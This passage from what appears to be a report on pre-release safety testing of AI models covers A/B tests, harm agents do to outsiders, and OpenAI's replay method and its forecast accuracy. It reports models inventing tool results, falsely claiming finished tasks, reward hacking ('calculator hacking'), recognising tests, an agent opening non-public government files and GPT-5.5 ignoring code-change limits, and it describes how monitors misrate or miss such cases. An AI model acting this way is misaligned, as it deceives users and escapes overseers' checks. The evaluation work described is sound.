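Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to join, especially when the researchers are looking for harm. Ordinary A/B tests rarely meet that standard. Informed consent can make the sample less representative, because people who volunteer may differ from those who do not. For a study that might hurt someone, a less representative sample still seems better than experimenting on people without their consent.

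Companies could object that the usual alternative, releasing a new version to everyone, is worse because it exposes far more people and leaves no control group to learn from. That is a good reason to keep a small control group while the harm is only a possibility, but not to leave the other 99% on the new version once the evidence suggests it is harmful.

### Harm to people outside the test

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it about two months later, in August. If a company released an update on the eleven-day schedule in the earlier example and took as long to learn of such an incident, everyone would have had the new version for about seven weeks by then.

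The consequences of an agent's actions can be easier to contain inside the company because fewer people use the system. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal use of a long-running agent after incidents.

An A/B test can miss harm that an agent does to the owner of a website it visits, because the owner is in neither arm and the person who gave the agent its task may be pleased with the result and rate it highly. The results can also be skewed when the person harmed uses the same product. If an agent in the new arm sends a misleading email to someone in the old arm, that person's bad experience counts against the old version.

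The developer can find such harms in the agent's own records. Software can check each action against the limits set by the user and the developer, then compare the rate of violations between the two versions, as it would with crashes. This works only where someone has defined the limits in a form that software can check. The developer also has to keep the records long enough, since it could not investigate an incident reported two months later if it deleted them after 30 days.

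Outsiders need a way to report problems too, since they have no thumbs-down button and may not know which company's agent visited them. Developers can make this easier by having each agent identify itself to the sites it uses and by publishing a contact address. A website's owner could then send the time of the visit, and engineers could match it to the session and the version responsible.

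## Replaying past conversations through a new model

Canary releases, A/B tests and long-term studies need some people to be using the new version. Replay can come earlier because the new model answers past conversations without users seeing its responses. OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation and used it before releasing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tested how well the method predicts bad behaviour.

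### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it, including the model's answer. It also removes account identifiers and other identifying information.
2. The new model answers the chosen message.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of bad behaviour that the developer has not seen before.
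4. The developer adds anything it finds to its list, then fixes the instructions for an automated grader for each kind of behaviour. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After the release, the same graders check a sample of real answers, and the developer compares the rates with the forecasts.

OpenAI already had offline tests, including one built from real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, but these tests cannot show how often bad answers occur in ordinary use. Models can also recognise many tests and may behave differently during them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations from ordinary tests. It recognised the ordinary tests mostly by their format, such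 as exam-style questions.

### Forecasts for three releases

The researchers drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which all reason before they answer. They used each model's conversations to make the forecast for the next model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, because both models were already in use.

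Graders built on GPT-5 looked for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The simplest thing to predict is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For harmful content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), while the test built from difficult messages predicted seven (54%). Three of that test's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult messages seven, but ten is a very small number of cases.

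Predicting the exact rate is harder. Across all three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. If replay forecasts that 10 answers in 100,000 will contain harassment, an error of that size means the true rate is either 15 or about 6.7. On a service that gives 10 million answers a day, that is 1,500 or about 667 such answers instead of the expected 1,000.

Whether that error matters depends on the old model's rate. If it was 2 in 100,000, the new model is much worse in either case, and the forecast is a clear warning. If it was 8 in 100,000, the forecast is too imprecise to establish whether the new model is better or worse. Half of the errors are larger than a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says the largest are roughly a factor of 10.

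Williams and colleagues also compared replay with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
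| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Stating things its own reasoning shows to be untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking (described below) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. For the last three behaviours, the old rate was the closer prediction. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score over all 20 was no better than the old rates'.

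Replay did best on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption of no change on eight out of 11, compared with three out of nine elsewhere. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers divided the results, because an assumption of no change will always do badly on rates that changed. A developer also learns which rates those are only after the release. But those are the behaviours a developer most needs a warning about, and assuming no change can never provide one.

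The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results from live use.

After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which made replay look better by comparison. The corrected forecasts beat the difficult messages by a margin that chance would produce about 5% of the time, and Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

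### Calculator hacking

OpenAI found a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

When the researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations, their automated audit found calculator hacking. The same audit would have found it before the release. Replay can therefore reveal a fault that is absent from the original conversations, because the new model produces it when answering them. The researchers consider this limited evidence, since it is one case of a fairly common behaviour. They knew of no other significant new fault in these releases, so they could not test the audit on others.

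Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own live use, so that a change in what users were asking could not explain any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates. They concluded that most of the largest errors arose because the simulation ran the model differently from the live service. Without that problem, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main cause it suspected, but it has not published new forecasts to show the improvement.

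### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one session. A developer usually cannot recreate everything those actions touched. Testing an unreleased model on live systems instead could leak data or damage someone's work.

Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a second model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and network services that it could read but not change.

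To check realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would produce. But GPT-5.4 had also written the simulated responses, so it may have overlooked flaws that another model would notice. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models can still recognize a test from inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and newer models are better at spotting them.

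OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes using this method before a release. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same internal sessions and graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse in several categories. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Almost all of these cases were minor. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached 4.

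OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway. That may have been reasonable for faults this minor, but it shows that a worse replay result does not automatically stop a release.

### Tests with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

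Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with rates from live use. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the recent private data in the main study. They were still good enough to separate common faults from rare ones, and the replays also showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But covering 95% of the forecasts meant allowing for a true rate up to about 11 times higher or lower than predicted.

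The method's errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours more typical of agents, such as misreporting tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as they were for the rest. About two thirds of the chats in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and such short chats give a model few chances to make the mistakes that arise in long tasks.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model is being deceptive. Without the reasoning, the average forecast error for deception and similar faults rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

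Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 judge their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. This may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks, or that Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary mistakes. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order, but that doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

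An outside evaluator can use WildChat to test a publicly available model and repeat the test after each update. To catch a regression before release, the evaluator would need early access from the developer.

### What replay misses

Replay cannot measure very rare harms. OpenAI says it does not expect its current tests to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that gives 10 million answers a day, a harm at that limit would occur 50 times a day. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Developers could replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then adjust the estimate to account for the oversampling, but the researchers leave this for future work.

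The method also measures only the next answer, not how the conversation would develop after it. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but this may not hold for harms that grow over weeks, such as dependence. The earlier messages can also hide a change, because models tend to copy their style. A new model that flatters people may flatter less when it continues a conversation that began with a more sober model.

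Replay avoids the user bias that skewed OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025, but it catches flattery only if a grader checks for it. OpenAI had no such check at the time, and the 2026 study did not include sycophancy among its 20 behaviours. The closest behaviours it included were emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, and replay underestimated both for GPT-5.4.

An automated audit can look for faults that are not on the list, but it may misjudge their severity. For the system card, OpenAI took real severity-3 cases from its coding agents and removed the matching category from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2, but fewer than half as 3. Staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they could easily miss a new kind of serious misbehaviour.

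Using the same graders before and after a release can hide their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the live result even though the true rate is twice as high. The reported errors therefore measure how well replay predicts the graders' results, not how well it predicts the true rate.

The replayed conversations are a limited sample. The main study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People who discuss their health or a crime may be more likely to choose a temporary chat, so the sample may include fewer of the conversations where a bad answer would matter most. Removing identifying details can also distort the results. OpenAI suspects that this step made some of GPT-5.5's answers look like fabrications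 when they were not.

OpenAI researchers ran all of these tests, and there appears to be no independent replication. Another company with a chatbot could attempt one, but outsiders cannot check forecasts against private conversations.

### Replay compared with a canary release

| | Replay | Canary release |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the bad answers | Nobody | The users in the canary |
| What limits the detection of rare harms | Computing power and the supply of past conversations | The number of users and the time available |
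| Users' reactions | Not visible | Visible, including complaints and ratings |
| Faults in the live servers or the app | Mostly missed | Visible if engineers compare the two versions |
| Changes in what people ask | Missed | Partly visible |

Replay catches common faults more quickly than a staged rollout, without exposing users to them. In the worked schedule from the start of the report, a fault spoiled one answer in fifty, and the 1% stage produced 2,000 spoiled answers in a day. Replaying 10,000 conversations would produce about 200, which is plenty for a grader that can recognise them.

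Replay could also save time on rarer faults if the developer has enough computing power. By the formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 10 to 15 cases in 100,000 takes about 785,000 answers from each version. A 1% canary on the same service would take about eight days to collect that many. However, a replay would need almost four times as many conversations as OpenAI sampled from GPT-5.2.

Replaying more conversations does not correct errors in the simulation itself. If the simulation makes a behaviour look half as common as it is, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Having the old model answer the same conversations helps, because some of the distortion will affect both models equally. A canary avoids the problem by using the live service, and its control group accounts for changes in what people ask, which make forecasting harder. Williams and colleagues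 found that the typical behaviour's rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

Replay would probably have missed the faults that Anthropic's users reported in 2025 and 2026. The routing error depended on which server received a request, and replaying a saved conversation without its hour-long pause would not have triggered the caching bug. Engineers need real traffic, or a very close copy of the live system, to find faults like these.

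Canary users may get worse advice without knowing that they are in a test, while replay risks the privacy of people whose conversations the developer reuses. Those people allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, but few probably imagined an unreleased model answering their old messages. For most harms, replay seems less risky, provided the developer removes identifying details properly. It is also safer for outsiders when the model is an agent, as long as the tools are simulated.

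According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before its public release. Replay can inform both reviews, since the company has past sessions from both employees and the public.

A developer can also use the forecast to set a rollback trigger for the canary. If OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 had applied to the service in the worked schedule, engineers would have expected about two cases among the 100,000 answers on the first day of the 1% stage, but found about 35. They could then have paused the rollout to work out whether the model or the simulation was at fault, before the behaviour spread to about 3,500 answers a day at full rollout.
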